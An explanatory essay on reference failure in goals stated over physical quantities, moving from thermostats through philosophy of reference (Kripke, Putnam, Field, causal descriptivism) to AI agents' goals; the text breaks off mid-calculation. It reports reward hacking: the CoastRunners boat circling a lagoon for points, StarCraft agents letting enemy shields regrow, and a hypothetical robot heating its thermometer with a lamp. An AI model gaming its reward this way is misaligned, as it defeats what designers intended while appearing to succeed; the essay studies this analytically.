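# Reference failure in goals stated over physical quantities

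## What it takes for a goal to refer to a physical quantity

Many machines have goals stated over physical quantities. A thermostat holds a temperature, an autopilot holds an altitude, and a warehouse robot lifts a box to a set height. Such a goal works only if its terms pick out the right things. The thing, property or quantity that a term picks out is its referent. Reference failure occurs when a goal term picks out the wrong quantity, no quantity, or no single quantity. Philosophers approach the problem by asking how a word like "temperature" comes to be about anything, while engineers encounter it when a machine pursues the wrong quantity.

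A controller might be required to keep a room at 20 °C. An engineer writes the word "temperature" in the requirement, and a programmer writes code that switches on the heater whenever a variable, `room_temp`, falls below 20. The variable gets its value from a wall thermometer, in which a small bead changes its electrical resistance as it warms and a circuit converts the resistance into a number. The requirement is about the temperature of the air in the room. Physical causes connect the air to the bead and the bead to the variable, but only the programmer's decision connects the variable to the word "temperature".

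The heater responds only to the variable. If the afternoon sun falls on the thermometer, the controller will hold `room_temp` at 20 while the room goes cold, even though the code contains no mistake. What the variable tracks depends on the devices connected to the code. The same code would regulate the water level in a tank if someone replaced the thermometer with a float and the heater with a valve.

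Even a thermometer that works perfectly can show a reading that differs from the air temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as the digits on a display, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object, usually with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires assumptions about the instrument, its surroundings and its calibration, so the same indication can support different outcomes. For example, if a thermometer on a cold outside wall reads 20, the air is at 20 °C assuming the wall doesn't affect the sensor, but at 21.5 °C assuming the wall cools the sensor by 1.5 °C. A programmer who copies the reading straight into `room_temp` has made the first assumption, probably without noticing.

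It is also unclear which link in the chain the variable is about, since its value rises and falls with the air, the bead and the voltage alike. Philosophers of mind call this the distality problem. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson asks why a certain state of a toad's brain is about a worm when a worm-shaped image on the toad's retina causes that state just as reliably. Garson defends an answer by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who granted that there is no principled way to choose if a creature has only one detector. But if sight and sound can each produce the state alone, the state is no more about the image than about the noise, and the animal that causes both is the natural candidate. A sceptic can reply that the state is about "the image or the noise". Dretske's answer is that some animals can learn new signs of the same object, so there is no fixed list of signals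 that the state could be about instead.

By this standard, an ordinary wall thermostat is like the creature with one detector. Adding a second thermometer on another wall, working on a different principle, strengthens the case that `room_temp` is about the air, provided the program can run on either instrument alone. Unlike toads, designers can also say what they meant, but theories of reference disagree about how much a speaker's intention can do to fix a referent.

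### Agents, rewards and models

An agent, in de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, is any person or thing that acts in order to achieve a goal. The room controller qualifies, barely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard picture of how a more capable agent works. At each time $t$ the world is in some state $w_t$, meaning the way things are at that moment. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which depends on the state but may reveal only part of it. The agent uses the observation to update an internal state $z_t$, and a rule called a policy, written $\pi$, turns that internal state into an action. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy, typically by trial and error. "Good" here means high reward, where the reward function $R$ is the rule that turns states or observations into the number that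 training pushes upward. The agent's task is to maximise the expected total:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $s_t$ the state and $s_0$ the starting state. For the room, a natural reward is minus the distance from 20. But the distance of what? The designer could write $-|T_{\text{air}}(w_t) - 20|$, which concerns the air, or $-|o_t - 20|$, which concerns the reading. The two agree for as long as the thermometer tracks the air. They come apart once the agent can do more than switch a heater, because an agent with a robot arm and a lamp can earn a perfect score on the second by warming the bead.

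The usual notation hides this. Murphy explains that researchers often assume the observation fully reveals the world's state, and then use one letter, $s_t$, for the world's state, the observation and the agent's internal state. This simplification is harmless in chess, where the whole board is visible, but in a physical problem it treats the last links of the chain as the same thing, so the notation cannot distinguish a warm room from a warm bead.

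The difficulty with writing the goal over the air is that the machine can access the air only through observations. It has to estimate the air's temperature, and for that it needs a world model, the representation an agent uses to predict the world, including the kinds of thing the agent assumes exist. (The literature also calls this the agent's ontology.) *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines a world model by its function, predicting how observations or states will change under the actions the agent might take. Some world models predict the next camera image, some predict physical variables such as positions, velocities, masses and friction coefficients, and others predict a string of numbers that a neural network has learned to compute.

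Many of these variables are latent: the model infers them, and no sensor measures them directly. In an engineer's heating model, the air temperature in the far corner is a latent variable with a name and a unit. A learned model may have hundreds of latent variables with no labels, and there may or may not be a combination of them that follows the room's temperature.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world in the agent's model, according to how desirable that state is. De Blanc considers defining utility over the agent's inputs instead, as the theoretical agent AIXI does when it maximises the values arriving on its reward channel. The advantage is that the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent changes its model. De Blanc still finds this unsatisfactory, because an agent's builders care about changes in its environment, and any signal is only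 a proxy for those. A goal over inputs has a stable referent, though usually the wrong one, while a goal over the world can have the right referent but depends on a model that may be mistaken or later replaced.

A simulator is a program that computes how an artificial world behaves. The robot-learning paper *A Survey* (2025) treats simulators as external environments for training and world models as internal representations. The distinction is not sharp, since Zhang and colleagues count a physics simulator as a kind of world model once engineers have tuned it to match a real scene. In a simulated room, the temperature is a stored number that the reward function can read exactly, which is not possible in a real room.

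### Three forms of failure

A goal term has the wrong referent when it picks out a quantity other than the intended one. For example, if the thermometer hangs above a radiator, `room_temp` tracks the hot air there while the rest of the room is at 16 °C. A term has no referent when the quantity does not exist, as in an instruction to keep constant the amount of caloric in a room, caloric being the weightless fluid that many chemists once thought heat was. A term's referent is indeterminate when nothing settles which of several quantities it picks out. If the air is at 18 °C near the floor and 23 °C near the ceiling, the term "room temperature" is indeterminate unless the instruction or someone's intention determines which height or average counts. Metrologists call a mild version of this definitional uncertainty, the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from vagueness in the definition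 of the quantity.

The early history of thermometers shows that it can be hard to tell which form one is looking at. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, reproduces a comparison of thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury thermometer reads 25, the alcohol one reads 22 and the water one reads 5. By interpolation, in a room where the water thermometer reads 20, the mercury one would read more than 40.

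Operationalists and realists disagree about what an instruction to keep the room at 20 degrees would have referred to before anyone had a theory to choose between the liquids. An operationalist holds that each type of thermometer defines its own standard of temperature, so the word refers to three quantities and the instruction is indeterminate until someone names the liquid. A realist holds that temperature is an objective property and that at most one of the thermometers measures it correctly, so a controller using either of the others has the wrong referent. They agree on the readings, but their diagnoses differ because they disagree about what fixes the referent of a quantity word.

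Philosophers often reserve "reference failure" for cases with no referent. Han (2010), in *There Is No Such Thing as Reference Failure*, gives the usual examples, such as "Pegasus" and "Vulcan", which purport to name something but do not. Han argues that the idea is confused even in these cases, because an arrow can miss only if there is a target, and a name without a bearer never had one. The objection has less force against engineers, because a designer usually has a quantity in mind before anyone writes the code, and the code can fail to refer to it. Han's own account of the concept suits engineers fairly well, since it treats failure as a discrepancy between the purpose of an act of referring and its outcome.

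The broader usage also has a precedent. Han reports that the philosopher David Kaplan listed three ways a pointing word such as "that" can fail to refer. The speaker may be hallucinating, pointing at the wrong sort of object (a flower taken for a man in disguise), or pointing at too many objects at once ("that vine" said of two intertwined vines). Han doubts that the flower case is a failure to refer, since the speaker has singled out an object and merely misdescribed it.

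Another of Kaplan's examples is closer to the thermostat. Without turning round, a speaker points at the place on the wall where a portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used to hang, and says it is a picture of one of the century's greatest philosophers. Someone has since hung a picture of the politician Spiro Agnew there. On Kaplan's early view, the speaker refers to the picture of Agnew. In much the same way, a thermometer that the cleaners have moved to the windowsill refers to the temperature at the windowsill, and the heater will act on that reading.

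### A correct referent and a badly chosen goal

A goal can also refer to exactly the quantity its designer named and still be a bad goal. The best-known case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

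The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Every link in the chain was intact, since the score variable held the score and the agent raised it. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a textbook treatment, describes the score as in effect a proxy for winning, meaning a second quantity chosen because it usually goes along with the first. DeepMind (2020) treats the episode as a case of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to the goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that the agent is rewarded only for the net change in some measure of progress,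 so a lap ending where it began brings no reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add that the layout of the course also mattered, and that without the lagoon the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever. These explanations concern the choice of quantity and the setting, and none of them suggests that "score" referred to something other than the score.

In some cases, whether the reward refers to the right quantity depends on what the designer meant. Suppose the room controller earns a point for every degree by which it warms the room, and it can also open the window. It will learn to chill the room and warm it again, all night. If "warming" meant the sum of every rise in temperature, the reward referred to the right quantity and the designer should have asked for something else. If it meant how much warmer the room ends up, the reward referred to the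 wrong quantity.

Dharna and colleagues describe a real case with this structure, from a benchmark in which teams of agents fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The benchmark's designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and measured damage as the loss of hit points or shield points. Some enemy units regrow their shields, and the agents learned to leave those units alive, let the shields recover and then strike again. Whether the variable referred to damage depends on whether "damage" means the total points removed or how much worse off the enemy is.

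The designer's reaction to the behaviour usually distinguishes the two diagnoses. The designer might say "that is not the quantity I meant", or "that is the quantity, but I wanted something else". The owner of the thermometer above the radiator gives the first answer. The CoastRunners researchers would give the second, since nobody disputed the points total. For the StarCraft agents, the evidence somewhat favours the second. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the behaviour maximised reward under the existing system but was obviously not ideal for effective play. However, he was criticising the tactics, and his comment doesn't settle what the word "damage" was supposed to cover.

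The test is weakened because people who dislike a result tend to say they never meant it. It works better if we ask the designer what value the variable should have had at that moment. In the room with the radiator, the designer says 16, but the variable was 20. In the lagoon, the designer agrees that the score was high. If the designer has no answer, even on reflection, the term was probably indeterminate in that case all along.

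The diagnosis matters because the repairs differ. Moving the thermometer fixes the radiator case, but counting points more accurately would not have got the boat around the course. The common label "reward hacking" does not distinguish the two kinds of failure. Dharna and colleagues apply it whenever an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, whether by heating the bead or by circling the lagoon. Reference failure can occur without a clever agent, as the thermostat above the radiator shows, but a more capable machine makes it worse because it has more ways to change a reading without changing the quantity behind it.

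The designer of the room controller can walk over to the wall and check. It is much less clear what to do when the theory behind the word "temperature" changes, when the machine replaces the model in which its designers wrote the goal, or when the only evidence is a camera image. Can a physical goal keep a determinate referent under those conditions, and which ways of specifying it make that more likely?

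## How a word for a quantity gets its referent

The programmer who named a variable `room_temp` assumed that the word "temperature" referred to something. Philosophers of language have several accounts of how a word gets a referent. Each account uses facts about speakers and their surroundings to determine what the word refers to, if anything. The accounts mostly agree when speakers know what they are talking about, but disagree when speakers are mistaken, as people were about heat for most of history.

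### The description theory

According to the description theory, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a word refers to whatever fits the beliefs a speaker associates with it. An engineer might believe that temperature makes mercury expand, that it evens out between bodies in contact, and that it rises near a stove. If those beliefs are true of exactly one quantity, the engineer's word "temperature" refers to that quantity.

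Nobody gets everything right, so later versions require only that most of the beliefs fit, with some counting for more than others. Saul Kripke set this version out in order to attack it. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, compares the believed properties to shareholders in a company, a few of whom hold non-voting stock. If the speaker believes that the referent has properties $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, one way to write the requirement is

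$$\sum_{i\,:\,\varphi_i(y)} w_i \;>\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

where the left-hand sum covers only the properties that $y$ really has. The word refers to $y$ if $y$ alone meets the condition. If nothing meets it, or if two things do, the word has no referent.

Kripke's best-known objection to description theories concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. The only thing many people know about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Their description then fits Schmidt, but when they say "Gödel" they are surely still talking about Gödel. Speakers can also know too little to describe one particular person. Someone who can say of Richard Feynman only that he was "a physicist or something" has no description that fits him alone, but still refers to him. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming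 and Necessity*, considers this "ignorance and error" argument Kripke's most powerful against description theories.

The Schmidt case has a counterpart for quantities. Many people, if asked, would say that temperature is how much heat a thing contains. That description roughly fits thermal energy, which is a different quantity. A lukewarm bath has more thermal energy than a cup of hot tea, even though its temperature is lower. On the description theory, these people refer to thermal energy when they set a thermostat, so a controller that did what they asked would count a large cool hall as hotter than a small warm kitchen.

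Kripke also requires that the description not lead back to the word itself. A person who identifies Einstein as the discoverer of relativity, and relativity as Einstein's theory, has not picked out anyone. "Temperature is what thermometers measure" has the same flaw if a thermometer is defined only as an instrument that measures temperature.

This account of reference does worst when it makes a term's reference depend on every other term in a scientific theory. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) points out that, on this view, all the terms of a false theory fail to refer, and since scientists will probably replace today's theories too, today's terms probably fail as well. An error anywhere in thermodynamics would then mean that the goal "keep the room at 20 °C" doesn't refer to any physical quantity.

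### Kripke on samples and standards

In Kripke's alternative, someone introduces a word by pointing at a thing or describing it. Others then learn the word and intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A man who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" because he likes the sound has no such intention, so his use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. Later speakers need to know almost nothing about the referent. Kripke offers this as a better picture than the description theory, but doubts that he has a complete theory.

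Kripke holds that a description used to introduce a word fixes the word's referent but does not become its meaning. In his example, someone stipulates that one metre is to be the length of a certain stick, S, at a time $t_0$. "One metre" is then a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "The length of S at $t_0$" is not rigid, because it would have picked out a greater length if someone had heated the stick. So S might not have been a metre long at $t_0$, even though the person who made the stipulation knows without measuring that it was. Kripke treats "100 °C" the same way, as a name for a temperature fixed by the boiling of water at sea level, though he notes that this is not quite precise because the pressure at sea level varies.

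The distinction matters to an agent with a goal because the agent chooses between actions by comparing situations, most of which will never happen, and the goal term may pick out different quantities in those situations depending on how it refers. For example, the robot can warm the thermometer's bead with a lamp. If "room temperature" means "whatever this thermometer shows", the lamp raises the room temperature. If the designer used the thermometer only to mark out a quantity, the lamp does not change that quantity and makes the thermometer wrong. But rigidity is a feature of the designer's word, and a program that stores only the reading lacks it.

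Kripke gives a similar account of heat. People first identified heat as whatever causes a certain sensation, and scientists later discovered that it is the motion of molecules. If our nerves had been different and light had given us that sensation, light would still not have been heat. The discovery corrected people's beliefs about heat without changing what the word referred to.

He says much less about temperature. He mentions that physicists identify it with the average kinetic energy of molecules, then leaves it aside, partly because someone must also set the scale and partly because the statistical notion of temperature may not be quite the same as the thermodynamic one. A designer who writes "20 °C" needs the scale, because no sensation picks out 20 degrees, even if a sensation might fix what "heat" refers to.

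The procedure fails when the sample is too mixed. Kripke allows for a few pieces of fool's gold in the original sample of gold, since the word applies to the kind that almost all the pieces belong to. If the sample turns out to be thoroughly mixed, he thinks speakers might declare that there are two kinds of gold or drop the word. The original act of naming doesn't determine which they do.

### Putnam on surroundings, experts and effects

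Hilary Putnam reached a similar view through a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a complicated compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam imagines an English speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth who are exactly alike in their thoughts and feelings. He concludes that "water" refers to H₂O when the first speaker says it and to XYZ when the second does, so a speaker's state of mind cannot by itself determine the referent. The local samples determine it, because "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as those samples. Scientists may need a long time to find out what counts as the same liquid. The thermostat code is a simpler case of the same kind, since it regulates the level in a tank once someone connects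 it to a float.

Most philosophers accept that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. This view is called externalism, and New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now".

Putnam also pointed out that speakers divide the work of referring. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could. A programmer who cannot define temperature can rely on physicists and standards laboratories in the same way. The New Statesman notes a difficulty, since Putnam also wants 17th-century and 20th-century speakers to mean the same by "water". The earlier speakers had no experts who could have distinguished water from XYZ, so the reference of their word must depend entirely on the samples. Early users of "temperature", with their rival thermometers, were in much the same position.

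It is hard to point at a sample of electric charge. In "Explanation and Reference", Putnam proposed that speakers can instead introduce a term for a physical magnitude by causal description. According to Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science* (2007), the speaker says that by the word they mean "the magnitude that is responsible for such and such effects". For charge, the effects might be sparks, or the pull of a rubbed glass rod on scraps of paper. In a similar example from Kripke, the astronomer Leverrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, by describing it as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of others. Putnam considered causal description a customary way to introduce a magnitude term, but not the only one.

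For temperature, the description might be "the magnitude responsible for the number on this thermometer". This succeeds only if there is one such magnitude.

### The qua problem

A Siberian tiger is also a tiger, a feline and a mammal. A speaker who points at one and introduces a word could be naming any of these kinds. Many things are causally present when a term is introduced, and the qua problem ("qua" is Latin for "as") is the question of which one the term refers to.

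A thermometer on a wall presents the problem in a sharp form. The air warms the bead by contact, and the walls warm it by radiation. The bead settles at the temperature where its gains and losses balance, which for small differences is approximately

$$T_{\text{bead}} = \frac{h_c\,T_{\text{air}} + h_r\,T_{\text{walls}}}{h_c + h_r}$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ measure how readily the bead exchanges heat with the air and with the walls. In an old house with the air at 22 °C and the walls at 16 °C, a bead that exchanges heat equally readily with both will settle at 19 °C. The temperature of the air is responsible for the reading, and so are the temperature of the walls, the weighted average of the two, the temperature of the bead, and a voltage in the circuit. The word "temperature" may rule out the voltage, but every other candidate is the temperature of something in the room.

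Dretske's remedy for the toad, a second way of detecting the same object, helps with only part of this problem. A second thermometer that works on a different principle gives us a reason to discount the first one's bead and voltage as the referent. But if the second thermometer also absorbs radiation from the walls, it doesn't help separate the air's temperature from the walls' temperature.

Raatikainen describes the usual repair, due to Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, which requires the person introducing a name to have some general category in mind, such as "animal". He regards this as a small concession to the description theory, because later speakers need not associate the right category with the word. For the thermometer, the category would be "temperature of the air". This works well for a modern engineer, who inherits the word "temperature" from other people, but it could not have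 helped whoever first introduced the word, because it uses the very word whose referent was in question.

The speaker's interests can also narrow the choice. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam took natural kinds to be relative to interests, and that he must therefore replace a single notion of "same substance" with a series of notions, each relative to a theory. Quantities seem to depend on interests in a similar way. Two people in the same room could point at the same thermometer and name different quantities. A heating engineer concerned with comfort has reason to mean the weighted average, because people lose heat to cold walls too, while someone drying herbs may care only about the air.

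### Whether "phlogiston" could fail to refer

Other critics complain that causal theories make reference too easy. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought combustible things contained and gave off in the flame. No such substance exists, and burning usually takes up oxygen from the air. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, examines Devitt's formula that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use. Oxygen prompted the use of "phlogiston", so by this formula "phlogiston" refers to oxygen and the chemists were right that phlogiston exists. Devitt suggested in conversation that the aspect must be "appropriate". Cummiskey answers that this doesn't help until someone explains what makes an aspect appropriate. Something always prompts the use of a term, so without such an explanation no theoretical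 term could fail to refer.

Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* adapts an example from the philosopher Berent Enç that shows why a referent picked out only as the cause of some effect is of little use. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed one morning and names whatever destroyed them "Snowwhite". The next day he finds his teacup broken. He has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he had inferred something about the culprit, from tooth marks or footprints. An engineer who defines a quantity as "whatever made the reading fall on Monday" likewise can't tell whether the same quantity made it fall on Tuesday, when the cause may be a loose wire.

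Raatikainen replies that the critics caricature Kripke's account. In that account, the causal chain runs from earlier speakers to later ones, and the person who introduces a word may do it purely by description. "Phlogiston" can then work like "Jack the Ripper", a name for whoever committed a certain series of murders. There was no Jack the Ripper if each victim had a different killer, and likewise there is no phlogiston if burning things emit no substance that fits the description. The text of *Naming and Necessity* supports this reading. But Raatikainen accepts that a description fixes the referent of a theoretical term when someone introduces it, which is most of what the critics wanted, and the reply doesn't settle how much that description should contain.

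Putnam suggested that when a speaker's description fits nothing because of a factual mistake, we should charitably assume the speaker would accept a reasonable correction. Niels Bohr described electrons wrongly but later revised his description, so his word "electron" referred. Putnam thought that turning "phlogiston" into a word for oxygen would take an unreasonable correction. Hao objects that Putnam gives no criterion for telling reasonable corrections from unreasonable ones.

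### Causal descriptivism

Causal descriptivism is an attempt to supply one. On this view a term refers to whatever plays a described causal role, such as producing certain measured effects. Robert Nola proposed in 1980 that scientists who introduce a term $T$ form a belief of the type "all $T$ have a power $P$ which, in circumstances $C$, causes phenomena $O$". Stathis Psillos later gave the view a compact form, which Hao quotes:

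$$R(x) \;=\; x \text{ causes phenomena } \phi \text{ and } D(x)$$

A term refers to $x$ if and only if $R(x)$ holds. $D(x)$ describes how $x$ brings about the phenomena $\phi$. For "phlogiston", $\phi$ is burning, and $D$ requires that $x$ be a component of the fuel that leaves it in the flame. Oxygen helps to cause burning but fails $D$, because it comes from the air and combines with the fuel. Nothing both helps to cause burning and satisfies $D$, so "phlogiston" has no referent, as the critics wanted.

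Psillos admits that it is hard to decide how much to put into $D$. If $D$ contains too much, nothing will satisfy it once the science changes, and if it contains too little, "phlogiston" refers to oxygen again. He trusts scientists to strike a balance. Hao doubts that they always do. Early physicists firmly believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics denies. If $D$ includes that belief, they were not referring to electrons.

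Hao's solution is to include the experiment in the description $D$. One part of $D$ specifies the causal properties that produce the phenomena, and the other specifies the apparatus and surroundings in which the referent appears to have those properties. In a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, electrons behave as if they had a definite position and momentum because the trails are far too coarse to show quantum effects. Physicists in the early 1900s could not have said where their theory would break down, but they knew how to build the chamber, and their instructions still work.

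The account also handles a harder case than phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it. His theory was wrong, but how he made the gas and its effect on a candle flame identify it as oxygen, so Hao concludes that Priestley referred to oxygen when he described his experiments. "Phlogiston" still has no referent, because no experimental conditions produce a combustible part of fuel that escapes and causes burning.

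These verdicts seem right, but they depend on which beliefs go into the causal part of the description. Hao excludes Priestley's belief about absorbing phlogiston but includes the belief that phlogiston leaves the fuel. A reason for treating them differently is that Priestley had a jar of gas he could identify without his theory, while nobody had a jar of phlogiston. Still, the formula does not determine which beliefs to include, so that choice has to be made before applying it.

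Raatikainen calls causal descriptivism a non-starter that solves neither the qua problem nor the problem of empty terms. He is discussing the view that a speaker's description is "whatever stands in relation $R$ to my use of this word". Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, allows descriptions of roughly this kind, and adds that they need not fit perfectly. Because this view takes $R$ from the causal theory, it has that theory's problems. The causal descriptivism of Nola, Psillos and Hao is a different view, which takes its description from the scientists' account of how the effects come about, so Raatikainen's objection has much less force against it.

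Hao writes about unobservable entities such as electrons, but the method also applies to the thermometer. Suppose the bead is inside a polished shield and a fan draws air past it. The shield makes $h_r$ small and the fan makes $h_c$ large, so the reading follows the air's temperature. "The magnitude that produces the reading by contact, in this set-up" then picks out the air's temperature and not the walls'. Ordinary calibration in a well-stirred bath cannot separate the candidates, because everything around the bead is at the same temperature and they all have the same value. Hao also allows an experimental description to mention a room at about 20 °C, which is harmless when the term is "electron" but circular, and therefore useless, when it is "temperature". The description can mention melting ice and boiling water instead, because people can recognise them without a thermometer.

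### When the designer is wrong about heat

Suppose an engineer in 1790 designs the room controller, and believes that heat is a fluid called caloric and that temperature is how densely caloric fills a body. The controller must keep the room's temperature at 20 degrees on a mercury thermometer.

Under the description theory, the engineer refers to temperature if beliefs about stoves and mercury outweigh the belief about caloric. If the caloric belief outweighs the rest, nothing fits the description, so the requirement is about nothing. For Kripke and Putnam, the engineer refers to temperature either way but has a false theory of it. Psillos's formula gives no referent if $D$ includes the claim that caloric seeps into the mercury and pushes it apart. Hao's version can instead use instructions for building and marking the thermometer, which restores the referent.

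Asking the designer what value the variable should have also helps here. The engineer of 1790 and a modern one using the same instrument would give the same number in each room. This supports the theories on which they refer to the same quantity.

On the description theory, the instruction to keep the amount of caloric in a room constant isn't about anything, because "caloric" refers to nothing. On a purely causal theory, "caloric" refers to thermal energy, and a controller could carry the instruction out. Hao's account is harder to apply. When someone mixes hot and cold water in an insulated vessel, something passes from the hot water to the cold without loss, much as believers in caloric said. The word refers, at least in that experiment, if passing without loss is the property that identifies caloric, but not if the description also requires caloric to be a fluid.

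The theories' positions are reversed when the designer understands heat but misunderstands the thermometer. In the old house example, the air is at 22 °C, the walls are at 16 °C and the thermometer reads 19. The designer believes that the walls make no difference and thinks of room temperature as the temperature of the air. On the description theory, if that belief carries the most weight, the term refers to the air temperature, so the room is two degrees too warm and the heater should be off. If the term instead refers to whatever this thermometer responds to, the best candidate is the weighted average of the air and wall temperatures, so the room is one degree too cold and the heater should be on. Causal descriptivism agrees with the description theory if $D$ says that the quantity acts on the bead by contact. If $D$ also says that nothing else affects the reading, no quantity satisfies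 it and the term has no referent.

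## What happens to a quantity term when the theory changes

The engineer of 1790 was wrong about caloric, but later physicists still found a single quantity that the mercury thermometer tracked. A term's reference is less secure when a new theory separates two quantities that people had treated as one.

Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, the force with which gravity pulls on an object. People compared objects at the surface of the Earth, where the one with more mass also weighs more. Suppose someone from that time asks for the heavier of two rocks, a 3 kg rock on the Moon and a 1 kg rock on Earth. The Moon rock has more mass but weighs less, about 5 newtons compared with about 10. The philosopher Hartry Field uses a case of this kind in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. If "heavier than" had stood for nothing, people before Newton never said anything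 true when they called one thing heavier than another, which Field finds implausible. No third relation fits their usage better than having more mass or weighing more. He concludes that the phrase "sort of stood for" both relations, and that there is no fact about which of the two rocks was heavier in their sense.

Field thinks that Einstein then did to "mass" what Newton had done to "heavier than".

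### Field's argument about "mass"

Special relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and motion, has two quantities that resemble Newton's mass. A body's proper mass $m$, also called its rest mass, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass $M$ depends on the body's speed $v$ relative to the observer:

$$M = \gamma m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At everyday speeds $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that no balance could tell the two apart. Field's argument, which he published in 1973, runs roughly as follows.

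1. Newtonians held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Relativistic mass satisfies this at every speed, and proper mass does not.
2. They also held that a body's mass is the same in every frame of reference, that is, for observers moving at any constant velocity. Proper mass satisfies this, and relativistic mass does not.
3. No quantity satisfies both, so Newtonians had a false belief about mass whichever quantity they meant. A false belief about a thing doesn't prevent a speaker from referring to it, so neither mistake rules out a candidate.
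4. Nothing else in their use of the word favours one candidate over the other.
5. Much of what they said with the word was true, so it did not refer to nothing.

Field concludes that Newton's "mass" partially denoted both proper mass and relativistic mass, and fully denoted neither. He distinguishes this from ambiguity. A modern physicist who uses "mass" in both senses means one or the other each time, but Newton never meant one rather than the other. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim as less sweeping than arguments that all reference is indeterminate, because it concerns particular terms, with a specific reason for each.

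To decide which sentences are true, Field tries each candidate in turn. If $Q$ is the set of quantities that "mass" partially denotes, then a sentence $S$ containing the word is

$$\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } S \text{ is true of every } q \in Q\\ \text{false} & \text{if } S \text{ is false of every } q \in Q\\ \text{indeterminate} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with the same $q$ in every place where the word occurs. If Newton had put an object on a pan balance and reported that its mass was between 1.21 and 1.22 kg, the report would have been true, because both quantities lie in that interval. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is indeterminate, and so is "mass is the same in every frame". But the two joined by "and" make a false sentence, since each candidate fails one half of it.

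Field also suspects that many current terms are indeterminate in ways nobody has noticed. David Papineau objected that this undermines the rule. If "proper mass" is itself indeterminate, we have no determinate quantities to test Newton's sentences against, and perhaps every sentence is true on some candidates and false on others. The objection works against exact statements but less well against the weighing. If future physicists split proper mass into several quantities that differ by a billionth of a gram, the object's mass will still be between 1.21 and 1.22 kg on all of them. Papineau later argued, in *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), that nothing settles exactly which assumptions belong to a term's definition, but that this seldom makes its referent indeterminate.

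A designer can't remove the problem by insisting that "mass" simply refers to mass. Field grants that this sentence is true, but points out that we learn the word "refers" partly by accepting sentences like it. If "mass" has two candidate referents, then "refers" has two matching candidate relations. The sentence is true on either pairing, and it would have been just as true if Newton had said it.

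Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, deny that there is any indeterminacy. They hold that "heavier" stood for either mass or weight, and that we can never find out which. Field finds this "beyond belief", since nothing about how people spoke could have made it stand for one rather than the other. Even if Williamson were right, an agent given a goal that uses such a term would be no better off, because it could not find out which quantity the term stood for.

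### Three ways to increase the mass of some water

Suppose a machine has the goal "increase the mass of the water in this flask", and the flask holds 1 kg.

The machine could accelerate the flask to 0.6 of the speed of light. Then $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 1.25$, so the water's relativistic mass rises to 1.25 kg while its proper mass stays at 1 kg. For the water alone this takes about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ joules, the energy of a little over five megatons of TNT. But relativistic mass depends on the observer's motion as well as the body's, so the machine could get the same number with less energy by leaving the flask on the bench and sending the measuring instruments past it at 0.6 of the speed of light. Unless the goal names a frame of reference, even interpreting "mass" as relativistic mass doesn't determine whether the water itself has changed.

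It could instead heat the water by 80 °C. This takes about $4186 \times 80 \approx 3.35 \times 10^5$ joules, and energy has mass:

$$\Delta m = \frac{E}{c^2} \approx \frac{3.35 \times 10^5}{9.0 \times 10^{16}} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{kg}$$

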